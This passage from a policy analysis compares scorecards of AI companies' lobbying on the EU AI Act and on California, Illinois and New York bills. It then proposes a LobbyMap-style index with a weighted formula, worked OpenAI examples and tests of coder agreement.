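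Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' articles (10 of 25) but in only 3 percent of the Reuters articles (2 of 75), which makes 12 percent of all 100 articles. If the team had taken equal numbers from each set, the same rates would have given about 21 percent, so the combined figure mainly reflects how many articles came from each set.

None of these percentages estimates how often companies lobby. The study counts an act of lobbying only if a journalist finds out about it, an editor thinks it newsworthy, the researchers' search picks up the article, and the people labelling the article recognise the lobbying. Journalists never hear about most private meetings. In the first half of 2025, large technology companies held about three recorded meetings per working day with senior Commission staff and MEPs, a rate that readers could not infer from two Reuters articles. Lawsuits and fines,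 by contrast, leave public records, which may be why breaches and disputed readings of existing law were among the mechanisms the team found most often.

News reports can show that a practice exists, if the reporting is accurate, and which arguments reach the public. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15. A sample can also track changes in coverage if the method stays the same. The Reuters articles averaged about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and about three in early 2025. The increase may have occurred because companies became more aggressive, Reuters changed what it covered, or the Paris summit produced different stories.

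This sample would be a poor basis for comparing companies. The team kept a Reuters article only if its title contained one of 17 search terms, which included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek but not Anthropic or Mistral. A story about Anthropic was included only if its title contained another of the terms, such as "policy".

The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately, and their first choices matched exactly for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped labels they could not agree on. For example, they disagreed over whether Mistral's partnership with the German defence company Helsing amounted to economic coercion of the government, and removed the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Such discussion catches mistakes, but another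 team using the same list could easily reach a different total.

The list also doesn't record what each company asked for. Birhane and colleagues treat lobbying as a mechanism of capture whether a company wants a rule weakened or strengthened, so a letter in favour of mandatory audits could count. Wei and colleagues would call it capture only if the resulting policy harmed the public. The 249 instances are therefore not a count of captured policies. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show any effect on regulation, but they still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They also describe Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Zuckerberg as having formed a single super PAC, which confuses Leading the Future with Meta's separate committees.

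### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 safety index included a lobbying indicator that described what seven companies had done about the EU AI Act, state bills and federal preemption. The latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies with evidence up to 3 June 2026 and calls the indicator "policy engagement".

A panel of seven experts reads the evidence and grades each company in six areas, and the overall grade is the average. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the information sharing area and has no score of its own. It would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade if the panellists weighted the ten indicators equally, but they can choose their own weights, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

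Most readers see the overall grades, which reveal almost nothing about lobbying. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of Google's six policy entries records either resistance to a law, by the company or an industry group, or a call for federal rules in place of state ones. Google still received a B- for information sharing, the same as OpenAI. Under the grading guide, a company with a B "publicly supports most safety initiatives", so Google presumably earned its grade on the other nine indicators.

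The guide also grades companies on their support for regulation, not on whether their lobbying matches their public statements. To earn an A, a company must advocate stronger standards both in public and to legislators. A company would lose marks for openly opposing a bill, but would lose them for secret opposition only if someone found out. Unlike InfluenceMap's index of climate lobbying, the safety index does not score individual documents, so readers cannot trace a grade back to a specific document.

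In its key findings, though, the index concludes that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from their companies' commercial conduct and "legislative stance". Its own table does not support the point about legislation for xAI, because the only position it records for the company is Musk's support for SB 1047. The table omits xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, perhaps because the law at issue concerned discrimination. For Google DeepMind, the index compares warnings from Hassabis with lobbying by the parent company, although it notes that Google's own leaders do not regularly discuss extreme risks. Whether this shows a gap between public statements and lobbying depends on how far Hassabis speaks for Google.

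### The same events in three scorecards

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, records company advocacy and links to primary sources. The Future of Life Institute cites it as one of its inspirations and says the project was last updated in September 2025, before the Illinois bills. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes *Artificial Guarantees*. The list pairs things Anthropic and OpenAI say with things they do, but doesn't give dates.

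The table compares their accounts of four cases with the documents.

| Case | Future of Life Institute | AI Lab Watch | ControlAI | What the documents show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the EU AI Act | Lobbied in 2023 over models such as GPT-4 | Lobbied against rules that it seemed not to oppose publicly | Lobbied to reduce regulation | White paper of September 2022 on systems such as GPT-3; public criticism in May 2023 |
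| Anthropic on SB 1047 | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Neutral on the final bill | Lobbied against enforcement, testing and auditing | Asked for changes, then wrote that benefits "likely outweigh" costs |
| OpenAI on SB 53 | No public stance | Opposed | Not covered | Asked the governor to accept other commitments, without naming the bill |
| Meta on SB 53 | No public stance | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed | Not covered | Same as AI Lab Watch |

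The 2025 edition of the index was the first to give the wrong date for OpenAI's white paper, and the Institute repeated the error in the 2026 edition. In the 2025 edition, the link to one of the two sources for the claim carries a tag showing that someone reached it through ChatGPT, though this does not prove that the chatbot caused the error. The same entry also accused OpenAI of trying to delay transparency requirements and limit its liability, but neither is among the white paper's main requests. The 2026 edition dropped that accusation.

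AI Lab Watch made a different mistake about the AI Act, which, like the Institute's wrong date, makes the gap between companies' public statements and their lobbying look larger than it was. Altman criticised the law in front of reporters, and a Google vice-president argued at a public event against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk.

The Institute and AI Lab Watch interpret Anthropic's lukewarm letter on SB 1047 differently. ControlAI omits the letter and lists only the lobbying that came before it. Two of its comparisons pair a warning about catastrophe or extinction with Anthropic's requests on enforcement, but someone can believe the warning and still disagree about when the state should impose fines. ControlAI also writes that Anthropic wanted fines only after a catastrophe, but Anthropic accepted earlier enforcement in a few situations.

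Another pair is more serious because both halves concern testing and auditing. Anthropic called on governments to create testing and auditing regimes, and ControlAI accuses it of lobbying against those proposed in California. A letter from Anthropic asking legislators to delete the audits would establish that its lobbying contradicted its public position. But the annual audits remained in the bill after the amendments Anthropic won, so the company either did not ask for their removal or did not get it.

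The Institute and AI Lab Watch classify OpenAI's letter about California law differently. The Institute quotes it under preemption but records no stance on SB 53, while AI Lab Watch counts it as opposition to the bill. Recording no stance hides OpenAI's attempt to soften California's rules, and "opposed" suggests that the company asked for the bill's defeat. A short description of OpenAI's request would have been more accurate than either label.

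The Institute is also inconsistent in how it attributes groups' positions to companies. CCIA and Tech:NYC both had ties to Google and Meta when they opposed New York's RAISE Act. The Institute writes that Meta opposed the act "through multiple affiliated groups", but that groups "with ties to Google" opposed it. Meta also had a tie to the AI Alliance, but that hardly justifies the difference.

### Missing evidence and good conduct

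In the 2025 edition, 9 of the 21 cells in the lobbying table contained only a note that the Institute had found no public information, including Anthropic's and xAI's cells on the EU AI Act. In the 2026 edition, Anthropic's cell read "N/A" and xAI's read "No public stance". The original note meant only that a search had found nothing, whereas "No public stance" is a claim about the company, and "N/A" can suggest that the question never applied to Anthropic.

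AI Lab Watch similarly excludes Anthropic from the companies caught lobbying against the AI Act, which is accurate but no proof of restraint.

The Institute's panel does not seem to have rewarded companies for saying little about policy. The five companies with the least information in their policy entries, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, all received a D or D- for information sharing, though they also disclosed little on other subjects. Readers who use the table to count objections are more likely to reward silence. DeepSeek and Z.ai would then look friendlier to regulation than Google, because the table records no objection from either.

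Omissions can also make companies with long records look better than they are. The 2026 table lists OpenAI's endorsement of Illinois's SB 315 but omits the company's testimony two months earlier in favor of SB 3444, the bill with the liability shield. That testimony is the main reason to doubt OpenAI's record in Illinois.

### Chinese and newer companies

Six of the nine empty cells in 2025 belonged to DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The questions concerned American and European laws, on which a Chinese company may never have lobbied. The 2026 edition gives panellists background on Chinese regulation to address this, but Z.ai's cell is still blank. The edition also records that DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary security standard and that Alibaba helped draft a binding standard for labelling AI content.

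These additions show that DeepSeek and Alibaba took part in making rules, but not whether they tried to make the rules stricter. Silence may also have a different cause in China. According to a Reuters report that the Future of Life Institute cites, Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. The lack of a public statement from DeepSeek is therefore weaker evidence of its views than the lack of one from xAI.

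The Institute began to cover Mistral only in 2026, and the company's policy entry consists of a 2025 remark by its chief executive that EU regulation was in a "workable state". The entry omits Mistral's part in the 2023 fight over the AI Act, although two of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently brought up Cédric O's lobbying for an exemption that would have benefited the company. Readers of the index would take Mistral for a mild critic of the law, which seems too generous.

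### Scorecards by people who want regulation

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation and sent the White House its own recommendations for the AI Action Plan. Two of its ten information-sharing indicators measure cooperation with the Institute: whether a company answered its survey, and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The grading panel includes Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, which fought OpenAI over SB 53. The Institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest. It does not publish individual grades, so outsiders cannot check whether or how Revanur graded OpenAI's policy record.

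Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take the index more seriously. Four of the five American companies, all but Meta, were answering the survey at that point. By July 2026 Meta had answered and risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had stopped answering and fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, so answering the survey does not explain its whole rise. But the panel uses the answers as evidence, which gives companies that respond an advantage.

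When the Institute released the December 2025 edition, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Tegmark, the Institute's president, as saying that US AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards". His statement was less careful than the evidence in the index, since the Institute's own table records that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 three months earlier.

Carelessness explains the mistakes in that evidence better than bias does. If campaigning had slanted the evidence, most of the mistakes should make companies look worse, but they go in both directions. The misdated white paper makes OpenAI look worse, while the missing testimony on SB 3444 makes it look better. Leaving out Meta's positive comments about SB 53 hurts Meta slightly. The entry on Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action mentions the group's plan to back candidates but not Anthropic's ban on using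 the money for federal elections, which could help or hurt Anthropic depending on what the reader thinks of such spending.

ControlAI's list is slanted by design. It includes only inconsistencies, so a company cannot improve its standing by keeping a promise or supporting a bill. The list covers only two companies, so the absence of Google, Meta and xAI is not evidence that they were more consistent.

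## How to build an index of company positions on binding rules

Researchers who want to score AI companies' positions can borrow from LobbyMap, a climate policy index. InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank in London, has run it since 2015 to score what companies and their trade associations ask governments to do about climate change. By September 2024 the index covered about 600 companies and 300 associations. Readers can trace each score to its source documents.

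### How LobbyMap scores a company

InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* describes a grid for each company. The rows are 13 questions. Four are general, such as whether the company supports climate regulation at all. Seven concern types of policy, such as carbon taxes or renewable energy, and two concern how openly the company reports its own lobbying. The columns are seven kinds of source:

- company websites
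- social media and other company media
- answers to a standard climate questionnaire
- submissions to governments, including papers obtained through freedom of information requests
- news reports
- statements by the chief executive or chair
- financial filings

Analysts put each piece of evidence in a cell and score it on a five-point scale. For evidence about a government proposal, +2 means the company strongly supports the proposal or asks to make it stronger, +1 means it generally supports the proposal, and 0 means its position is unclear. A score of −1 means the company is unsupportive or supports the proposal with conditions that would weaken it, and −2 means it opposes the proposal. The rule about conditions would be useful for AI, because companies often praise a bill and ask for changes to it in the same letter.

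The analysts also rate each item's importance from 0 to 10, so that a detailed submission counts for more than a slogan. Among sources, they give the most weight to submissions to governments and statements by top managers, and they weight specific policies more heavily than general questions. They exclude evidence older than five years. The result is a score from 0 to 100 for the company's own lobbying.

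InfluenceMap scores trade associations by the same method. Its analysts then rate the strength of each company's link to an association from 1 to 10. A board seat strengthens the link, while publicly disagreeing with the association weakens it. InfluenceMap publishes the resulting "Relationship Score" beside the company's own score, then combines the two into a letter grade from A+ to F.

### Criticisms of LobbyMap

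LobbyMap's scores depend heavily on the benchmark InfluenceMap uses. Future 500's *Demystifying InfluenceMap* explains to businesses that LobbyMap measures support for policies in line with the Paris climate agreement. For general questions, the analysts use findings from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and prefer those linked to the deepest cuts in emissions. Keidanren, Japan's main business lobby, objected in 2020 to a claim that it was sabotaging climate policy. Its director Masami Hasegawa said that decarbonisation was not the only goal that mattered, according to a Financial Times article listed by InfluenceMap. Someone who shares that view could accept every fact in LobbyMap and still reject the scores.

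No AI equivalent of the IPCC has set out how strict audits or licences need to be, so an AI index could measure only whether a company supports binding duties, not whether those duties are wise. A company that fights a badly written bill would get −2, and readers would have to decide whether it deserved blame.

LobbyMap also combines speeches and lobbying into one score. Suppose a chief executive's speeches earn +2, the company's submissions to government earn −2, and the two carry equal weight. The average is 0, the same as for a company whose position is unclear. Readers can find the contradiction in the individual cells, but not in the overall score. An index of AI companies is meant to show such contradictions, so it needs separate scores for speeches and lobbying.

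Some evidence from other industries suggests that companies' public statements and lobbying differ. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, collected 9,917 public stances by 836 large US companies on issues such as climate change, abortion and race. Companies that lobbied more also gave more to campaigns, but their public stances were only weakly related to either. But most of those issues were far from the companies' core business, so the finding may not apply to AI developers talking about AI law.

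InfluenceMap says its system gives identical results no matter who does the scoring, but its methodology reports no test in which two analysts scored the same documents separately. InfluenceMap claims less about hidden lobbying, which it compares to the underwater part of an iceberg.

### Six questions

An AI index could use six questions, each about a duty or power that a law could create. For each one, the table gives a request that would score +2 and one that would score −1. The last column gives trial scores for OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law.

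| Question | Example of +2 | Example of −1 | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly independent audit required by law | Developer decides whether outsiders assess it | Yearly independent audits: +2 |
| Incident reports | Report to a named authority by a deadline | Report only what the developer considers serious | Mandatory reports of critical incidents: +2 |
| Liability | Developers stay liable for negligence | Protection for developers that publish a safety plan | No blanket protection: +1 |
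| Licensing | Government permission before release | Notification instead of permission | Mandatory evaluation, but no approval: −2 |
| Power to halt training | An agency or court can stop a training run | Power applies only after harm has occurred | Rejects blocking releases; does not mention training runs: blank or −2 |
| International limits | A treaty limit with inspections | Voluntary standards instead of a limit | Compatible national frameworks, no limit: 0 |

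In the blueprint, OpenAI strongly supported some duties and flatly rejected a power that Anthropic was asking for that same month. Averaging the scores makes the document look lukewarm. The average is +0.6 if the coder leaves the question on halting training blank, and about +0.2 if the coder infers that a company opposed to blocking releases would also oppose stopping a training run. Anyone building an index should therefore publish a score for each question and treat any average with suspicion.

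The blueprint's request for preemption affects all six questions, so it needs a separate entry that compares the duties in force with and without preemption.

The scale measures how specific and binding a duty is, but not how strong. SB 315's audits check a developer against a safety plan it wrote itself. A company that endorsed those audits would get the same +2 as one that asked for audits against a government standard. A short note on what the duty requires would help more than extra points on the scale.

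### Collecting dated items

Each entry in the index should cover one act, such as a letter, a speech or a payment, by one company on one question on one date. For each entry, the researcher should save a copy of the source and record who acted, whom they addressed, and which version of the bill was under discussion.

The saved copy matters because companies describe their own past favorably. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI "has supported" California's SB 53. Thirteen months earlier, while the legislature was still debating the bill, Lehane had asked the governor to accept other commitments in place of state requirements. The Next Web gave a different account from Lehane's in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Lehane's sentence could still be true if it refers to support for the law after Newsom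 signed it. With dated items, a researcher can record both positions without choosing between the two accounts.

Some documents should appear in both the columns for stated and lobbying positions. For example, a company that publishes its letter to a governor has told the public and the official the same thing.

InfluenceMap compares companies' positions with a government's proposal only if the proposal is still close to its original purpose and lobbying has not changed it much. AI bills rarely meet that condition for long. A better rule is to score each request against the bill's text on the day of the request. Anthropic's July 2024 request to limit early enforcement of SB 1047 would then get −1 on liability, and its cautious letter about the amended bill would get 0 or +1. A researcher who looked only at the final bill would miss the July request.

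An index of AI company positions needs to group reports that tell the same story and keep only the earliest, because news reports repeat one another and one statement can easily turn into twenty items. Conway and colleagues did this with the 74,222 articles and press releases they found, which left 51,978.

### Which sources show a company's side

The sources differ greatly in how well they show whether a company wanted a rule strengthened or weakened. The table ranks them and gives each a suggested reliability score from 0 to 1.

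| Source | What it shows about direction | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own wording for a clause | The side it took and how far it would change the duty | 1 |
| Letter, testimony or registered position on a numbered bill | The side it took, though "concerns" can be ambiguous | 1 |
| Campaign spending | The side taken on a candidate; on a rule only if the group names it | Up to 1 |
| Officials' notes of a meeting | Usually the side, in an official's words | 0.8 |
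| News report with a named source or quoted document | Often the side, but the reporter chose the passage | 0.6 |
| News report with an anonymous source | Sometimes the side | 0.3 |
| US lobbying reports and the EU register | Only the subject | 0 |

The values are a starting point, and other researchers could defend different ones. Lobbying registers get a value of zero because they do not show which side a company took, though they help researchers find letters and meeting notes. LobbyMap does not use them either, although InfluenceMap is considering adding them.

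An index built from this list would still miss much of what companies say in private. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reports that in 2025 the bill's opponents were making most of their complaints in Senator Wiener's office. Such complaints enter the index only if someone in the room writes them down or talks to a reporter. Researchers could recover some of them by asking the staff of every bill's sponsor the same short list of questions after the legislative session.

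### The formula

Each item has a score *s* from −2 to +2 and a weight *w*. The weight is the item's reliability multiplied by its attribution, which runs from 0 for an act that has nothing to do with the company to 1 for the company's own act. The position is the weighted average:

position = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The researcher calculates the index twice, once from the company's public statements and once from its lobbying. The gap is the stated position minus the lobbying position, and it ranges from −4 to +4. A positive gap means the company sounded more favourable to binding rules in public than in its lobbying, and a negative gap means the reverse.

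### A worked example: OpenAI in April and June 2026

The following numbers illustrate the method and are not a verdict on OpenAI. The example treats safety duties for frontier developers as a single question to keep the arithmetic short.

In April 2026, a spokesperson told Munis that OpenAI strongly supported efforts to improve transparency and reduce risk in AI safety protocols. That is general support, so it scores +1. The same month, OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits over disasters. The testimony scores −1 because the bill would have weakened developers' liability in exchange for some disclosure. The gap is 1 − (−1) = +2. A coder who looked only at liability could fairly score the testimony −2, making the gap +3.

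By June OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, which mandates audits. The endorsement scores +2, with a weight of 1. In the same weeks, Leading the Future, a super PAC network that OpenAI's president had helped to fund, was spending millions against Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act. That spending scores −2, with a weight of *a*, the share of the campaign that the researcher attributes to OpenAI. The results below assume that OpenAI's stated position is still +1.

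| Attribution (*a*) | Calculation | Lobbying position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 ÷ 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.25 | (2 − 0.5) ÷ 1.25 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | (2 − 2) ÷ 2 | 0 | +1 |

The direction of the gap between OpenAI's public statements and its lobbying depends on how much of the campaign is attributed to the company. Its lobbying did more for binding rules than its statements did if it had no part in the campaign, and less if the campaign was entirely its own.

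The gap is zero when *a* is one third. The evidence about Brockman's gift and Lehane's early advice supports only "partial" attribution, which could mean a value above or below that. One way to avoid choosing an arbitrary value is to set *a* to the Brockmans' share of the money. They gave $25 million of the $80.8 million that the super PACs raised, or 31 percent, which puts the gap at about −0.05. But this method counts a couple's personal money as OpenAI's and ignores who chose the targets. It would be more honest to publish the gap as a range, along with the value of *a* at which the sign changes.

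Other judgements in the example are just as contestable. Fortune (2026) reported that Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. A coder who believed this might score the campaign −1 instead of −2, and the gap would then change sign at *a* = 1/2 instead of 1/3. The score for the stated position could also be too low, because OpenAI's June blueprint asked for annual audits in federal law, a specific binding duty that would normally score +2. Using +2 makes the gap 0, +0.8 and +2 for the three values of *a*, so it is never negative.

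The way a researcher counts items can change the result. Entering ten advertisements against Bores as ten items, with *a* at 0.25, would lower the lobbying position from 1.2 to about −0.9, so one campaign should count as one item. But the formula then gives a single letter as much weight as an $8 million campaign. Rating each item's importance from 0 to 10, as InfluenceMap does, is one way to address this, but it adds another judgement on which coders may disagree.

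### The same attribution rule for every company

Observers tend to attribute political groups to the companies they distrust. In March 2026, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) called the super PAC Leading the Future "affiliated with OpenAI" and the candidates it had supported "pro-OpenAI". OpenAI rejected that link three months later. Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's leaders, told Fortune that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to elect Bores.

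Fortune reported that by late June, groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million. A researcher has to use the same value of *a* for Brockman's gift to Leading the Future and Amodei's gift to Public First.

In this case the rule would make no difference to Anthropic. Its June framework, its endorsement of SB 315 and the advertising for the author of a safety law each score +2, so the average is 2 whatever the value of *a*. Attribution changes a company's score only if the group's positions score differently from the company's own. The same rule would lower Anthropic's score if a group it funded attacked a supporter of audits, even though it may look like favouritism here.

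A company's link to a super PAC is easier to establish when the company gives its own money. Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026) lists the AI company Perplexity among the donors behind the campaign against Bores. This makes Perplexity's link to the group clearer than OpenAI's, although Perplexity attracts far less attention.

LobbyMap's separate score is the better solution for trade associations. The Chamber of Progress asked legislators to oppose SB 315 on the day the Illinois House passed it, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The association lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners. If a researcher found no letter from Google itself, the formula would make the association's −2 Google's entire lobbying score, however small its weight, because a weighted average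 of one item equals that item. With separate scores, Google would have a blank for its own lobbying and −2 for the association's, next to a rating of how close Google is to the association.

### Agreement between coders

Two coders should score every item without seeing each other's work. The share of items on which they agree is a poor measure of reliability, because most public statements by AI companies are mildly favourable. If each coder gave +1 to a random 80 percent of items and 0 to the rest, they would agree on about 68 percent of items by chance.

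Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic, measures how much coders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It can also give more weight to a disagreement between +2 and −2 than to one between +2 and +1. Researchers usually look for at least 0.8. The index should include the alpha for each question and a separate one for attribution, where agreement will probably be lowest. If coders cannot agree on licensing, for example, that question should be defined more clearly or dropped.

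Language models could do part of the work. *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (Morio and Manning, 2023) turned LobbyMap's evidence into a test set of about 10,000 documents. According to *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of the field, the models of that time scored only 31 to 57.3 percent on it, depending on how strict the measure was. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) describes a later system, built with InfluenceMap's data, that finds relevant passages and suggests a score with a reason.

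Conway and colleagues had a small OpenAI model read the 51,978 articles, then checked its work. People reread 200 of the stances it had found and judged that 3.5 percent were not stances. A comparison with other lists suggested that the model had missed fewer than 10 percent of stances. An index of AI companies would need its own check, because deciding whether an amendment weakens an audit clause is harder than deciding whether a company took a side on abortion.

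Using language models to score the index would create a conflict of interest that climate researchers do not face, because the companies under study make the best models. An index could use models from several companies to find items and suggest scores, and compare how each model scores its own developer with how the others score it. There will probably be only hundreds of lobbying items, so two people could read them all.

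### Missing data

If InfluenceMap's analysts search for evidence and find none, they mark the cell "not scored" and spread its weight over the other cells in the same row. InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* explains that each company therefore has its own set of weights. This is fairer than treating silence as neutrality, but if the only evidence on a question is a chief executive's speech, the row's whole score depends on that speech. Companies with very little recorded activity get no score.

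An AI index should leave a question blank when a company's position on it is unknown. Suppose a company has endorsed audits, but researchers can't find its positions on the other five questions. Its average is +2 if the index counts only the answered question and +0.3 if it counts the blanks as 0. Neither number is informative, since the true average could be anywhere from −1.3 to +2, depending on the other five positions. Publishing that range would discourage anyone from ranking the company above a competitor with a long and mixed record.

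Researchers should also record how thoroughly they searched. A blank entry after three freedom of information requests is stronger evidence of absence than one after a web search, as the Future of Life Institute's empty cells showed.

### Why treaties leave so little evidence

The question on international limits will have the most blanks. There is no treaty text on frontier AI for companies to propose changes to, so they have expressed their positions only in speeches, articles and meetings.

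In his July 2026 post, Lehane listed several of these. The heads of leading AI companies had discussed an international framework around that summer's G7 summit, with five other countries taking part. Altman then proposed a US-led forum in the Financial Times, which would set standards and give countries and companies that followed the rules access to the technology. Hassabis published his own paper. By September, Lehane wanted compatible international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop". That statement scores +1 because it supports limits in general without naming a duty, an inspector or a penalty.

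The lobbying column would stay empty. What a chief executive tells a foreign leader at a summit does not appear in US lobbying reports, which cover contacts with US officials. Governments usually keep negotiating drafts confidential, and EU institutions must refuse to release a document if doing so would harm international relations. No committee invites letters from the public. Without a lobbying position to compare with the company's public statements, a researcher cannot calculate a gap and should not use the company's views on national bills as a substitute.

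The index can use other records when officials withhold a draft agreement. They may still release the briefing notes they prepared for a meeting with a company. If governments sign a treaty, each will probably need national laws to carry it out, and companies will then write letters about numbered clauses again.

### Replies, corrections and updates

Companies should see their items before publication and have a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to respond. InfluenceMap accepts comments on its scores at any time and reports over 500 exchanges a year with more than 200 companies and associations. The researcher should correct factual errors, print disagreements beside the score, and add any new document the company supplies if the public can read it too.

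A company's reply should not remove an item from the index. WIRED reported that Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight. The index should include that explanation next to the April score but keep the score, because Illinois legislators heard the testimony without the explanation. A company that does not reply should not lose points, because the index would then measure cooperation with its authors.

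LobbyMap's scores change too slowly to track AI companies. InfluenceMap updates its assessments of the most important companies every week, but evidence from the last three years still counts substantially. OpenAI testified for SB 3444 and endorsed SB 315 about five weeks apart. Averaging the two gives +0.5, a position the company never held.

One solution is to let a new action replace an older one on the same question, while keeping the old score visible in the history. Both actions should be of the same kind, so a blog post could not replace testimony. Otherwise a company could improve its score just by issuing a press release. An action that isn't replaced should expire after a year, but spending should count for as long as the group keeps spending.

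### Gaming the index

If investors or journalists began to use the index, companies would learn how it works. Investors might well use it, since conflicts between climate commitments and lobbying became a key issue for activist shareholders in 2022 (*Corporate Climate Lobbying*, 2024).

The easiest way for a company to shrink its gap would be to stop calling for regulation in public, which would lower its stated position without changing its lobbying. The index should therefore always show the two positions beside the gap and never rank companies by the gap alone.

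Companies could also wait to endorse a bill until their support no longer matters much. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. They covered independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and said that the recent jump in AI capabilities had led it to reconsider. The endorsements could still matter, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after it passed the legislature. But a company takes a bigger risk by speaking up before the committee vote, so each item in the index should record the bill's stage when the company endorsed it.

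If an index relied only on written evidence, companies could improve their scores by raising objections in conversations instead of letters. This would be hard to prevent, but interviews with legislative staff would help, as would laws that required lobbyists to report which side they took.

### Testing whether the scores predict anything

If a company's past positions show what it wants, they should help predict what it does next. Researchers could test this by freezing the scores on a fixed date and publishing a forecast of each company's position on every question in the next round of bills. The start of the new Congress in January 2027 would be a good time for this test, because companies will have to respond to new AI bills.

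The forecasts need to be compared with a simple baseline, such as assuming that each company will repeat its last known position on a similar bill. If the index is no more accurate than that, its weights and multiplications do not improve the forecasts. It would also be useful to compare forecasts based on public statements with forecasts based on lobbying positions. If the public statements predict a company's letters just as well, critics have less reason to dismiss them as empty talk.

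OpenAI's record shows how such a test could fail. Scores frozen in April 2026, after the company testified for SB 3444, would have predicted resistance to any stricter California law. The Next Web reported that in August, with only days left in the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. Lehane later explained that one of the company's requests was a duty to warn an organisation promptly when a model under development breaches the organisation's security and accesses protected systems or data.

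Scores frozen in June would have done better, because they would have included the endorsement of SB 315. Even so, Lehane was warning states against "policy creep" in July, and two months later he wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". An index could not have accounted for the incidents and the jump in capabilities between those two statements. A failed forecast may therefore mean that the scores were wrong or that the company changed its mind for a good reason, and researchers would need many forecasts to tell these apart.

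The index will produce few forecasts for some time. Six companies and a few serious bills a year might produce 20, and someone tossing a coin has about a 6 percent chance of getting at least 14 of 20 right. The companies also influence one another, so the forecasts are not independent. For the first few years, the collection of dated documents would be more useful than the scores calculated from it.
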